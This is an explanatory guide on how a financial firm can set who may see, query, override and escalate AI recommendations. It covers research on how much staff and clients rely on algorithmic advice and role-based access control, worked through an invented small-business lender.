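# Who may see, override and escalate AI recommendations, and how much explanation each user needs

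## The users, the system and the four rights to be set

An AI decision-support system is software that proposes what to do about a case and leaves the decision to a person. It may propose that a bank refuse a loan, or draft a wealth manager's answer to a client's question. A recommendation here means any decision, score or drafted answer that the system proposes and a person may accept or change.

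Several people in a financial firm usually handle the same AI recommendation. An advisor explains it to the client, an analyst checks it against the accounts, an operations clerk acts on it, a reviewer tests the model behind it, and a manager answers for the resulting decisions. For each of them, the firm must decide what they may see and change, when they may override the recommendation, how much explanation they get, and what they must escalate.

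### From a score to an assistant

The simplest kind of system attaches a proposed decision to a credit score. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes how German banks handle consumer loans of up to about one million euros. The bank rates the applicant on its own data, such as income, spending and account history, and obtains a credit score from an outside agency, which reflects factors such as missed payments and the number of current loans. The bank's system combines these and shows a traffic light. Green means front-office staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear answer, so the loan officer brings in a risk analyst, who reviews the application individually and can decide largely independently of the system.

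The software in those banks follows fixed rules set by management, although some of the staff who use it call it AI. A machine-learning model instead uses past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, and the bank picks a cut-off above which the recommendation is to refuse the loan. Fixed rules are usually easier to explain than a learned model, but in either case the bank has to decide who may see and overrule the result.

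An assistant that runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, gives its recommendations as prose. These recommendations have no cut-off, and one wrong sentence can sit in an otherwise sound answer, so users may edit an answer instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. Morgan Stanley launched such an assistant for its financial advisors in September 2023 to give them quick access to about 100,000 research reports and documents (Fortune, 2023). A second tool turns recordings of client meetings into notes and draft follow-up messages, which advisors adjust before sending, according to *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, an account by the supplier, OpenAI.

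Under full automation, the system decides the case and carries out the decision without needing anyone's approval. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) distinguish between ways of keeping people involved. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in the decision as it happens. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong; fraud detection is one of their examples. A human in command holds final authority over the system and its purposes.

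Whether a system supports a decision or automates it depends on what its user is allowed to do, and a single bank can have both on the same screen. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), the plain-language account of the German research, reports that front-desk staff see the credit scores but have no authority to decide the clear cases. A green or red light is therefore close to an automatic decision, while a yellow light leaves the decision to an analyst.

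AI agents move further towards automation because they carry out a chain of steps themselves. Celent's *AI-Powered Workflow for Service and Operations* (2026), a consultancy's award sheet, describes Morgan Stanley's use of agents in client onboarding, account maintenance and the movement of money. A person may not get the chance to accept or reject what an agent proposes, so the bank has to set the agent's limits beforehand. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, says the bank must establish the limits of delegation, the consequence of errors and who can intervene. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) similarly proposes that the institution delegate bounded decisions to the machine and assign the power to approve or stop them to a human role.

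### The example lender

The example lender makes loans to small businesses. The firm and its figures are invented, and the amounts are in no particular currency. It receives 1,000 applications a month. A repaid loan earns 5,000 and a defaulted loan loses 45,000, so one default cancels the earnings from nine repaid loans. The lender's model estimates each applicant's risk of default and recommends refusal when the estimate is above 10%.

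That cut-off follows from the two amounts. If *p* is the probability of default, the average result of making the loan is

(1 − *p*) × 5,000 − *p* × 45,000 = 5,000 − 50,000*p*,

which falls to zero when *p* is 10%. A loan to an applicant with a 4% risk gains 3,000 on average, and a loan to one with a 16% risk loses 3,000. Close to the cut-off little is at stake: at 9% or 11% the average gain or loss is only 500. An override is worth most when the person knows something that moves the estimate a long way. Suppose the model puts a joinery firm at 16%, and the advisor has seen a signed two-year contract for which the form has no field. If the true risk is 4%, approving the loan gains the lender 3,000 on average that a refusal would have forgone. If the contract changes nothing, the same approval loses 3,000.

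The lender employs 12 advisors, 4 analysts, 8 operations staff, 2 model risk reviewers and 2 supervisors. Its staff override the recommendation 60 times a month, on 6% of applications.

### The five roles

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes the people around an AI system by their abilities, authority and responsibilities. It treats them as roles, so one person may fill more than one. A similar description fits the five roles in a financial firm.

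| Role | What the person does | What the person knows best | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Deals with the client and uses the recommendation in that conversation or decision | The client's circumstances, including those that fit no form | What the client hears, and the accuracy of what the advisor enters |
| Analyst | Examines cases or portfolios in detail and prepares decisions | Accounts, sectors and comparable cases | The reasoning behind a decision |
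| Operations staff | Process cases and exceptions to a set procedure | The procedure, and the usual faults in documents and data | Correct and timely processing |
| Model risk reviewer | Tests whether the model is sound and whether people use it properly, independently of its builders and users | The model's data, methods and limits, and its results over many cases | The verdict on the model and its use |
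| Supervisor | Manages a team inside the firm | The team's workload, targets and habits | The team's decisions |

Advisors know the kind of facts about a customer that a model is most likely to lack. A business customer advisor in Germany told Züger and colleagues about a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension was due to start. The money easily covered the gap, but the rating system treated him as having no income. An advisor would learn this early in a conversation with the customer. But the advisor may not know how the model weighs income against existing debt, and may want to make the sale.

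An analyst has less contact with the client but more time with the figures, and can compare this bakery with thirty others. Operations staff see a small part of each case, but they see many cases. A clerk who checks documents all day may not have been asked about the model, yet may be the first to notice that the turnover figure is blank whenever an applicant uploads a certain type of file.

Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, which corrects or stops a single output, from systemic oversight, which tracks results over many cases and leads to changes in the system or in how people use it. Advisors and analysts do real-time oversight, and the model risk reviewer does systemic oversight. A supervisor needs some of both, because problems can appear in a single loan or in the pattern of a team's decisions over a year.

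The last column of the table should name one role for each duty. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system and found that responsibility could become diffuse between two officially designated overseers. At the example lender, an advisor and an analyst who both sign a loan could each assume that the other had checked the accounts.

### The four rights

Access is what a person may do with the information in the system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it as the ability to make use of stored information and distinguishes permission to read from permission to write. An advisor at the example lender might be allowed to read a client's risk estimate and correct the client's address, but not to change last year's turnover. With an AI system, a firm must also decide who may question the model, for instance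 by asking what it would recommend for a smaller loan. Firms often grant access by role. InvestmentNews' *Wirehouse rolls out AI tools throughout its wealth management division* reported that Morgan Stanley at first reserved its AI notetaker for advisors and later opened it to other wealth employees.

An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, or a change to the inputs made in order to alter the recommendation. Suppose the model's estimate for a café is 12%. An advisor who approves the loan at 12% has overridden the model. So has an advisor who raises the sales forecast until the estimate drops to 9%, but in that case the file will show that the advisor followed a recommendation to approve. Correcting a typing error is not an override, even when it has the same effect on the estimate.

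Explanation depth is how much a user learns about why the system gave its recommendation and how the system works. It can range from a single line ("refusal: high existing debt") to full documentation of the model and its tests. In ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, people who use a model's output in their daily work receive information such as the relative importance of each factor, which they weigh with other evidence. Senior management needs a high-level understanding, as do compliance staff, who need more detail when they handle a complaint from someone affected by a decision. On this account, depth depends on the user's task, and the most senior reader may need the least detail.

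Escalation means passing a case, a doubt about the model or an incident to someone with more authority or independence. Users have a duty to escalate as well as a right. An advisor takes an unusual application to an analyst because the analyst has the authority to decide it. A clerk who keeps finding blank turnover figures should take the problem to the model risk reviewer, who has no stake in defending the model, though they may have no power to approve loans. If an assistant puts one client's details into another client's letter, the advisor who spots it must report the incident as well as rewrite the letter.

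Each of these rights is weak without the others. According to Gaube and colleagues, the capacity to intervene depends on understanding enough to recognise that action is necessary and having enough control to take it. An advisor who may override a recommendation but cannot see the reasons for it has to guess when to do so, and an advisor who notices a wrong figure in the reasons cannot stop the error without the right to override or escalate.

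### Authority and trust

Authority is what a person's job formally permits them to decide. Access does not confer authority, as the front-desk staff in German banks show. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* likewise treats an institution's authority to control decisions and a user's access to the running system as having separate bases. Trust, by contrast, is the organisation's evidence-based confidence that a person uses their authority well. A person receives authority with a job title on the first day, when the firm has little evidence about how they will use it.

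Two analysts at the example lender, one in his twentieth year on the job and the other in her second, are both allowed to approve restaurant loans that the model recommends refusing. Each has approved 40 such loans to applicants of similar risk. Eight of his borrowers defaulted, compared with two of hers.

| | Repaid | Defaulted | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analyst | 32 × 5,000 = 160,000 | 8 × 45,000 = 360,000 | −200,000 |
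| Junior analyst | 38 × 5,000 = 190,000 | 2 × 45,000 = 90,000 | +100,000 |

The junior analyst has the better claim to discretion over restaurant loans. Forty loans are not many, and chance could account for part of the gap, but the senior analyst's seniority is no reason to discount it. He may be judging restaurants by a market that has since changed, or may know the owners too well. Experience can also make people too strict. An advisor told Züger and colleagues that credit staff turn down a customer who looks sound because the bank once had a default in the same sector. The restaurant results are not evidence about the senior analyst's judgement of farm loans, where he may be the lender's best analyst. Trust should depend on both the person and the kind of decision, so the lender would do well to narrow his discretion over restaurants and leave the rest unchanged.

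Reliance is how far a user's decision follows the system's recommendation. Over-reliance means accepting wrong recommendations, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Reliance is separate from the firm's trust in the user. A firm can have good grounds to trust an analyst who relies on the model very little, if the analyst's departures from it turn out well.

### Least privilege and segregation of duties

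Two old rules from computer security and accounting give a starting point for setting the rights. The first, least privilege, limits people's access to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks" (*least privilege*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute). An operations clerk who checks identity documents does not need to change a risk estimate, so the lender does not give the clerk access to do so. The rule limits the harm that a mistake or a stolen password can do, and it shortens the list of people to ask when a figure has changed and nobody knows why.

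Deciding which information is necessary takes some judgement. An advisor could pass on a refusal after seeing only the word "refuse", but one who also has to notice when the model used the wrong turnover must be able to see that figure. A lender that defines the advisor's task too narrowly will remove the information that would have exposed the error.

Segregation of duties means that no one person can both take a sensitive step and approve it. In the payroll example in NIST's *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* explains that separating duties forces anyone who wants to commit fraud to find an accomplice, and that a second person also reduces errors.

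A firm can enforce the rule in two ways, which NIST calls static and dynamic. Static enforcement makes certain roles incompatible, so nobody at the example lender may be both an advisor and a model risk reviewer. Dynamic enforcement checks at the moment of action. Any of the four analysts may propose a sensitive change to a file, but the system accepts approval only from one of the other three. The rule also applies to the people who run the controls. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces the text of a US security standard under which security staff who administer access should not also administer audit. At the lender, whoever grants the right to override should not keep the only record of who used it.

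A second signature protects less against an error that both people share. If the advisor and the analyst both approve a loan from the same 6% estimate without opening the accounts, the second approval adds no independent check.

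## Measuring how far each group of users relies on recommendations

To judge whether a second signature adds a real check, the lender needs to know how far each group of staff relies on the model. The simplest figure to collect is easy to misread.

### Acceptance, over-reliance and under-reliance

The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that users follow. At the example lender, staff override 6% of recommendations, so the rate is 94%. This figure comes directly from the loan files, so an override made by changing the inputs counts as an acceptance.

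The acceptance rate does not show which recommendations people accept. Suppose the lender compares two groups of staff over a longer period. Each group has handled 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 were right and 100 were wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 870 of 900 | 890 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
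| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 60% |
| Under-reliance rate | 3.3% | 1.1% |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that users accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right ones that they reject. Both rates are lower for group B, although the two groups accept the same number of recommendations. If each decision is a yes or no, group A makes 890 right decisions, ten fewer than the model would have made alone, and group B makes 930.

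Neither rate means much alone, because a user who rejects every recommendation never over-relies and one who accepts every recommendation never under-relies. Someone who accepted 95% of recommendations at random would accept about 95% of the wrong ones. Group A accepts right recommendations 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so even its users are using some judgement. The gap for group B is 39 points.

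The rates also count all errors equally. Group A accepts 20 more wrong recommendations than group B. The lender lost 900,000 if those were approvals of borrowers who later defaulted, or gave up 100,000 if they were refusals of applicants who would have repaid. The lender should therefore calculate the rates separately for recommended approvals and recommended refusals.

The lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it may have to use past loans with known outcomes, or test cases with deliberate errors, to measure reliance. Wrong recommendations are also scarce. If the 12 advisors share the 1,000 monthly applications equally and a tenth of the recommendations are wrong, each advisor sees about eight wrong ones a month and takes a year to see 100. Even then, a gap between 80% and 60% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the lender will be able to compare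 groups reliably long before it can compare individuals.

### Separating influence from agreement

A user may accept a recommendation that matches what they had already decided. To find out whether the recommendation changed anything, researchers ask for an estimate before and after the user sees it, and calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

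Suppose an analyst puts a bakery's risk of default at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 12%, and settles on 18%. The weight is (18 − 20) / (12 − 20), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate.

The best weight depends on how good the advice is. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) write in *Algorithm appreciation* that a person who receives advice from one randomly chosen individual should generally average it with their own estimate, which gives a weight of 0.5, but people usually move only 30–35% of the way towards the advice. Advice that averages many people's estimates deserves more weight. In one of their experiments, participants gave a weight of 0.24 to a single person's estimate and 0.34 to an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. Although they relied more on the algorithm, they fell further short of the best weight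 for it, which was close to 1. A lender needs to know how accurate its analysts and the model are before it can tell whether the analysts' weight of 0.25 is too low.

The measure cannot be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice, and it suits estimates on a continuous scale better than yes-or-no decisions. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) point out that it also leaves out cases where advice persuades people that their first, uncertain choice was correct. For investment decisions, they instead compared how often people agreed with the advice before and after seeing it.

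Another method needs no first estimate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic sensitivity as the change in decisions when people see a more favourable score for the same individual. If reviewers approve 40% of applicants when they see the higher score and 30% when they see the lower one, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points. Assigning the scores at random makes the two sets of applicants comparable.

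Reliance on drafted text is harder to measure. An advisor who deletes one wrong sentence from a letter keeps nearly all of the draft but overrides the part that mattered. Measuring the share of text kept would make this look like heavy reliance, so the firm would learn more by counting the errors that remain in the letters advisors send. Counting approvals of an AI agent's steps can mislead in a similar way, because a user who confirms every step will record more approvals than one who lets the agent run, even if both stop it at the same mistakes.

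### Aversion and appreciation

Two papers gave the field its terms for opposite reactions to algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people forecast real outcomes, such as how well MBA students had done, judging from their applications. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a person's forecasts, usually their own, or a statistical model's. In four of the experiments, the researchers varied whether participants saw the results of the human forecasts, the model's forecasts, both or neither before choosing.

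The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model on the task about MBA students, and 90–97% more when ranking US states by airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's results and the human results, 610 saw the model do better, yet people who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model.

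Participants reacted more strongly to the model's mistakes than to human ones. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Four studies varied whether participants saw the model and a person perform. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four, but seeing the person perform lowered confidence in that person in only one.

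Logg and colleagues found the opposite reaction, algorithm appreciation, by giving people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the figure of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some read that an algorithm had produced the figure, and others read that it was the average of earlier participants' guesses. The weight of advice was 0.45 in the group that read it came from an algorithm and 0.30 in the group that read it came from people.

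The results are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues note that the people in the 2015 experiments who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. New users may therefore rely heavily on a tool at first, then rely on it less after its first memorable error. At the example lender, that error is more likely to be a blank turnover figure than a bad prediction, because a default may take a year to appear. The lender should measure reliance more than once, since a figure from the first month may describe users who have not yet seen the model fail.

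Letting users change a result can increase their reliance on the algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. A lender that removes all discretion from its advisors to make them follow the model could therefore make them less willing to use it. Whether more use is desirable depends on how good the model is.

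### Self-confidence and pay

People may reject a recommendation because they doubt the model or because they are confident in their own judgment. In the second of the 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each of 206 participants to one of three pay rules. Depending on the rule, participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth (an easy target), for forecasts within 5 percentiles, or for a low average error.

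People with the easy target were less likely to choose the model, although the difference from the 5-percentile group was borderline. They were about as confident in the model as everyone else (2.84 against 2.73 on the five-point scale), but the pay rule had made them more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67).

Logg and colleagues also found that people were attached to their own judgement. When people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% preferred an algorithm's to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Training that explains the model's accuracy may do little for users who accept that the model is accurate but believe their own judgement is better.

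Pay can also affect reliance. An advisor on commission has a reason to accept recommended approvals and contest recommended refusals, whatever they think of the model. Neither set of experiments tested commission, but the lender can look for this pattern by comparing how often advisors accept each kind of recommendation.

### Expertise and experience with the tool

Experts tend to give advice less weight. Logg and colleagues asked 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public to estimate a weight, forecast Tesla's deliveries and make two geopolitical forecasts. Everyone received the same advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or people. Members of the public gave the advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals heavily discounted it under either label. The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the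 public's when the advice was attributed to an algorithm, and about equally accurate when it was attributed to people.

That result is based on three forecasts, and the advice was poor on one of them, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. The researchers also acknowledge that the groups differed in more than expertise; 67 of the 70 professionals were men, against about half of the public sample. However, older studies found a difference in the same direction. Logg and colleagues cite a study in which practising attorneys gave less weight than law students to advice on likely verdicts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and performed worse.

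An expert who has relevant information the model lacks should give its advice less weight. The laboratory tasks gave experts little chance to use such information, but some workplaces do. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a child welfare hotline by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, who found that workers followed the recommendation less often when the displayed risk score was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. A senior analyst's low acceptance rate could therefore reflect either stubbornness or good information, and only the over-reliance and under-reliance rates can distinguish the two.

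Users' reliance on a tool can change as they gain experience with it, separately from their experience in the job. Lee and colleagues report Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges in Virginia used risk scores for felony sentencing less over time after courts introduced them. A high-quality tool can increase reliance. Yang and colleagues cite research by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened CVs less well because they relied too much on a high-performing AI. Improving a model could therefore reduce the number of wrong recommendations but lead users to accept a larger share of the wrong ones.

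### Bankers, customers and AI investment advice

The savings-bank experiment by Yang and colleagues measured reliance among financial staff and then among their customers. One of Germany's largest savings banks was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers from two branches each assessed ten past loans, drawn from a set of 24 that included both defaulted and repaid loans. For each loan, they rated the risk on a seven-level scale and advised for or against investing. They then saw the AI's risk rating and answered again.

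The researchers withheld the AI's advice on whether to invest so that the bankers would assess the rating critically instead of passively accepting a yes or no.

The bankers' investment advice matched the AI's in about 58% of cases before they saw its rating and in 70% afterwards, a rise of 12 percentage points. The average gap between their risk ratings and the AI's shrank from 1.4 levels to 0.9. Using the 70% acceptance rate to measure the AI's influence would have greatly overstated it, because most of that agreement existed before the bankers saw the AI's rating.

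The bankers' final advice was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.23). With only 27 bankers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain or loss. The bankers never met the borrower and worked from the same seven facts as the AI, including the borrower's income, occupation and reason for the loan, so they had no extra information like the joinery firm's signed contract. They earned ten euros for each correct answer drawn for payment, and no client could complain about a wrong one.

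The customers took part that October and November, and the researchers analysed data from 130 of them. Each decided whether to invest 100 euros in each of ten loans, received advice, and decided again. Some learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. The rest received the banker's advice with no mention of the AI. A lottery determined which customers would have one of their decisions paid out.

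Customers followed advice from a banker using AI 15.5 percentage points more often than advice from the AI alone, after adjustment for differences in the advice. On the four loans where the two sources gave identical advice and risk ratings, 79% of decisions matched the advice when a banker was involved and 68% when the AI was alone. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, though the 9-point effect could have been due to chance.

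The banker's involvement did not make the advice more accurate, since each source was right on seven of the ten loans. Customers also didn't seem to think that a banker and an AI together were especially accurate, because they followed the banker about as closely when nobody mentioned the AI. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the emotional reassurance of a human adviser. The descriptions may also have contributed, because customers who received a banker's advice read that the banker's pay rewarded good recommendations. An online experiment with identical advice and more similar descriptions produced consistent results.

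For the example lender, this makes an advisor's over-reliance more serious. Clients are more likely to act on a wrong recommendation when they hear it from an advisor than when they read it on a screen, even if the advisor hasn't checked it. Yang and colleagues warn that a banker's involvement could harm customers where the AI is unreliable.

### A score without a recommendation

Lee and colleagues tested professionals' reliance on a much larger scale, in admissions at a selective US university. During the 2022 cycle, admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10 for its predicted chance of admission. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score to show. The models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants.

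Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.21). Larger disagreements between the models had no consistent effect either.

Admission rates did rise steadily with the displayed score. Without the random assignment, an observer could have concluded that officers were following the score. Much of the pattern must have another cause, since strong applications tend to get both high scores from the models and favorable decisions from the officers. The same mistake is possible at a bank, where good accounts lead both the analyst and the model to a favorable assessment.

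Lee and colleagues could not rule out effects of up to about one percentage point. Only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed were admitted, so an effect of one point would have raised an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. They also could not tell whether officers ignored the score altogether or used it but disregarded modest differences.

The university presented the score as a rough guide to where admissions officers should direct their attention. No score triggered an admission or a rejection, and officers also had essays and recommendation letters to consider. By contrast, a loan officer who sees "refuse" beside an application receives a recommended decision.

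The admissions experiment offers a little evidence on workload, because application numbers had risen and officers were short of time. Lee and colleagues note that laboratory participants under time pressure tend to stay close to a displayed score, but the admissions officers showed no sign of doing so. Neither this experiment nor the bank experiment varied how busy people were, so they don't show how an operations team would respond if its queue doubled. The lender could compare how often its own staff accept known wrong recommendations on quiet days and on busy days.

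### Personal liability

Evidence from the courts suggests that an explicit recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no new prediction. Judges in Kentucky who set bail, the conditions for releasing a defendant before trial, already received a risk level of low, moderate or high for each case. In June 2011 a state law added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, without changing how risk was calculated.

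Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk cases as the comparison because the law made no recommendation for them. After the change, decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in low- and moderate-risk cases, from a base of 31%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's account of the study, reports this increase as 50% in relative terms.

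Part of that rise may have come from another provision of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases and adjusted for the remaining 20%. On that basis, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Cases one point below the boundary started from a rate of 18%, so a relative increase of that size would be about five to seven percentage points.

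Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a lenient mistake less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the state's advice. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The judges already knew the risk level, so a recommendation that only conveyed risk should have had no effect on them.

The evidence for this motive is indirect, since court records do not show what a judge feared. Some judges may instead have complied because they took the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted. In either case, they responded to more than the prediction.

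Lenders face a similar imbalance, as McKay observes. A default is a visible mistake, but nobody sees the repayments a refused applicant would have made. At the example lender, an analyst who approves a loan against the model's advice is blamed if it defaults, while one who refuses a loan against the model's advice will probably never hear about it again. If liability influences the analysts, they are likely to override recommended approvals more readily than recommended refusals, even where the expected cost to the lender is the same.

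Public scrutiny can raise reliance without improving results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. A lender's staff might similarly accept more recommendations after a publicised loss, but that alone would not show that they had become better at using the model.

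### Differences within a role

An average for a role can hide wide differences between the people in it. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia showed "tremendous variation" in how closely they followed risk assessment recommendations, even though they held the same kind of office and saw the same kind of tool (American Constitution Society, 2018).

The brief also found that reforms in both states had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Albright's large effect was on a different measure, decisions to set money bail. A recommendation can change the decision it addresses without having much effect on the outcome its designers wanted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on judges more widely in *Man and Machine* and conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also find substantial gaps in research on how responses vary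 between individuals.

The lender should therefore look at the spread within each group as well as the average. Suppose two of its four analysts accept nearly every wrong recommendation and the other two accept few. Training all four based on their average would waste the time of the two who accept few and might do too little for the other two.

### Evidence for each role

The bankers in the savings-bank experiment come closest to the advisor role, although they assessed loans without a client present. Neither that experiment nor the admissions and court studies measured reliance among a financial firm's analysts, operations staff, model risk reviewers or supervisors, so the lender would need to gather its own evidence for those four roles.

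Admissions officers and judges are partly comparable to analysts, since they examine individual cases and have discretion over the result. The lender could also test its analysts directly by having the system ask for their own estimate before showing the model's on one in twenty applications, chosen at random. That would give about 50 weight-of-advice measurements a month if analysts reviewed every sampled case.

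Hotline workers are a closer comparison for operations staff, who process many cases under a procedure. Operations staff do not need to estimate default risk in their job, so testing them with a file that has a known fault would be more useful than asking for an estimate. The lender could measure how many clerks pass a file with a blank turnover figure because the system has marked it complete.

Model risk reviewers seldom accept or reject recommendations on single loans. They would over-rely by accepting the developers' test results without noticing a fault in them, so the lender could include a known fault in a practice review. Supervisors usually see a case after someone on their team has decided it, and may defer to that person as well as to the model. To distinguish deference to the model from deference to the team member, the lender could give supervisors test cases in which the two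 disagree, and record which of the two they follow and how often that choice is right.

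## Deciding who may see, query and change what

People's access affects how well they use recommendations, as well as how much damage they can do. For example, an analyst can give an independent first estimate only if the system hides the model's estimate until the analyst has submitted theirs.

A firm can set access in four steps. It lists the objects people might see or change, lists the actions they might take, assigns permissions to roles, and adds the conditions a role alone cannot express.

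### Objects and actions

An error in something that every client's file depends on does more harm than an error in one client's file, though client data is the more obvious thing to protect.

| Object | Example at the lender | What a change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Client data | Turnover, debts, bank statements | The recommendation for one client |
| Recommendation | Refuse, 16% risk of default | The decision on one application |
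| Explanation | High existing debt | What staff and the client believe about one decision |
| Cut-off | Refuse above 10% | Every application near the cut-off |
| Prompt | Standing instructions to an AI assistant | Every answer the assistant drafts |
| Model settings | The data the model uses and the weight of each item | Every estimate |
| Logs | Who opened, changed or approved what | The evidence about everything else |

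An advisor who inflates a café's sales forecast puts one loan at risk. A supervisor with a lending target could do more damage by raising the risk cut-off from 10% to 12%. If that lets in 40 more applicants a month, with an average risk of 11%, and the lender loses an average of 500 on each of their loans, it loses 20,000 a month even though no single file looks wrong.

Permissions should also distinguish viewing a record from exporting it, and correcting a record from deleting it. An advisor at the lender has to open each of the roughly 83 applications they handle a month, but does not need to download them all at once. Nobody whose actions appear in a log should be able to change or delete that log.

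Querying means asking for something not yet in the file. An advisor who can ask about a smaller loan may be able to offer a refused client one the lender would approve. But an advisor who can try any figure can also find the sales forecast that brings a café's risk below 10%, and then enter it. The lender could let advisors vary the loan's amount and length, which the client chooses, and keep the client's accounts fixed.

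Queries can also reveal data that a person isn't allowed to read. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a user who has no access to salaries but can work them out from hourly wages and hours worked. An advisor who sees the risk estimate and every input except the owner's personal credit score may be able to guess that the score is poor. Before hiding a field, the lender should check whether users could infer it from the remaining fields.

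### Permissions through roles

In role-based access control, a firm attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, set out the model in terms of users, roles, permissions and sessions. A permission pairs an operation with an object, such as (read, risk estimate). The administrator keeps two lists:

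- *UA*, pairs of users and roles, such as (Maria, analyst)
- *PA*, pairs of permissions and roles, such as ((read, risk estimate), analyst)

One person can hold several roles, and several roles can carry the same permission. When Maria logs in, she opens a session *s* and activates some or all of her roles. If *A*(*s*) is the set of roles she has activated, her permissions in that session are

permissions(*s*) = { *p* : (*p*, *r*) is in *PA* for some role *r* in *A*(*s*) }.

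The system blocks any action outside that set. If Maria becomes a model risk reviewer, the administrator replaces one entry in *UA* instead of changing her permissions one by one.

Roles can also form a hierarchy in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones. This saves the administrator from granting everyone the same basic permissions separately, but a firm that copies its organisation chart into the hierarchy will give managers too much access. A supervisor placed above both advisors and analysts, for example, could both submit an application and assess it.

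Ferraiolo and colleagues express static segregation of duties as a set of roles and a number *n*. No user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. With the set {advisor, analyst, model risk reviewer} and *n* = 2, nobody at the lender can hold two of those roles. With *n* = 3, a person could be both advisor and analyst but not also model risk reviewer. In a role hierarchy, the rule also counts inherited roles, so it would expose the problem with the supervisor.

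In the role model, dynamic segregation restricts which roles a person may activate at the same time. The lender could let an analyst stand in for an absent advisor, as long as she does not use both roles in one session. But she could still submit a bakery's application as an advisor in the morning, log out, and assess it as an analyst in the afternoon. To prevent this, the system has to compare the names on the file, as it does when one analyst approves another's change.

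### Conditions on top of roles

A check of the names on a file depends on facts about the case, which a role does not contain. Attribute-based access control decides each request from such facts: who is asking, what they want to open, and the circumstances. NIST notes that nothing in the role model interferes with adding constraints of this sort. At the lender, a rule for client files might allow a person to read a file if all of these hold:

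- the person's role is advisor
- the person's branch is the client's branch
- the client is on the person's list
- the loan is no larger than the limit for advisors

With conditions, the lender needs five roles and three rules. Without them, it would have to build branch, loan size and client type into the roles. Suppose it has four branches, three bands of loan size, and separate teams for new and existing clients. Each of the five roles would split into 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions, making 120 roles for 28 employees.

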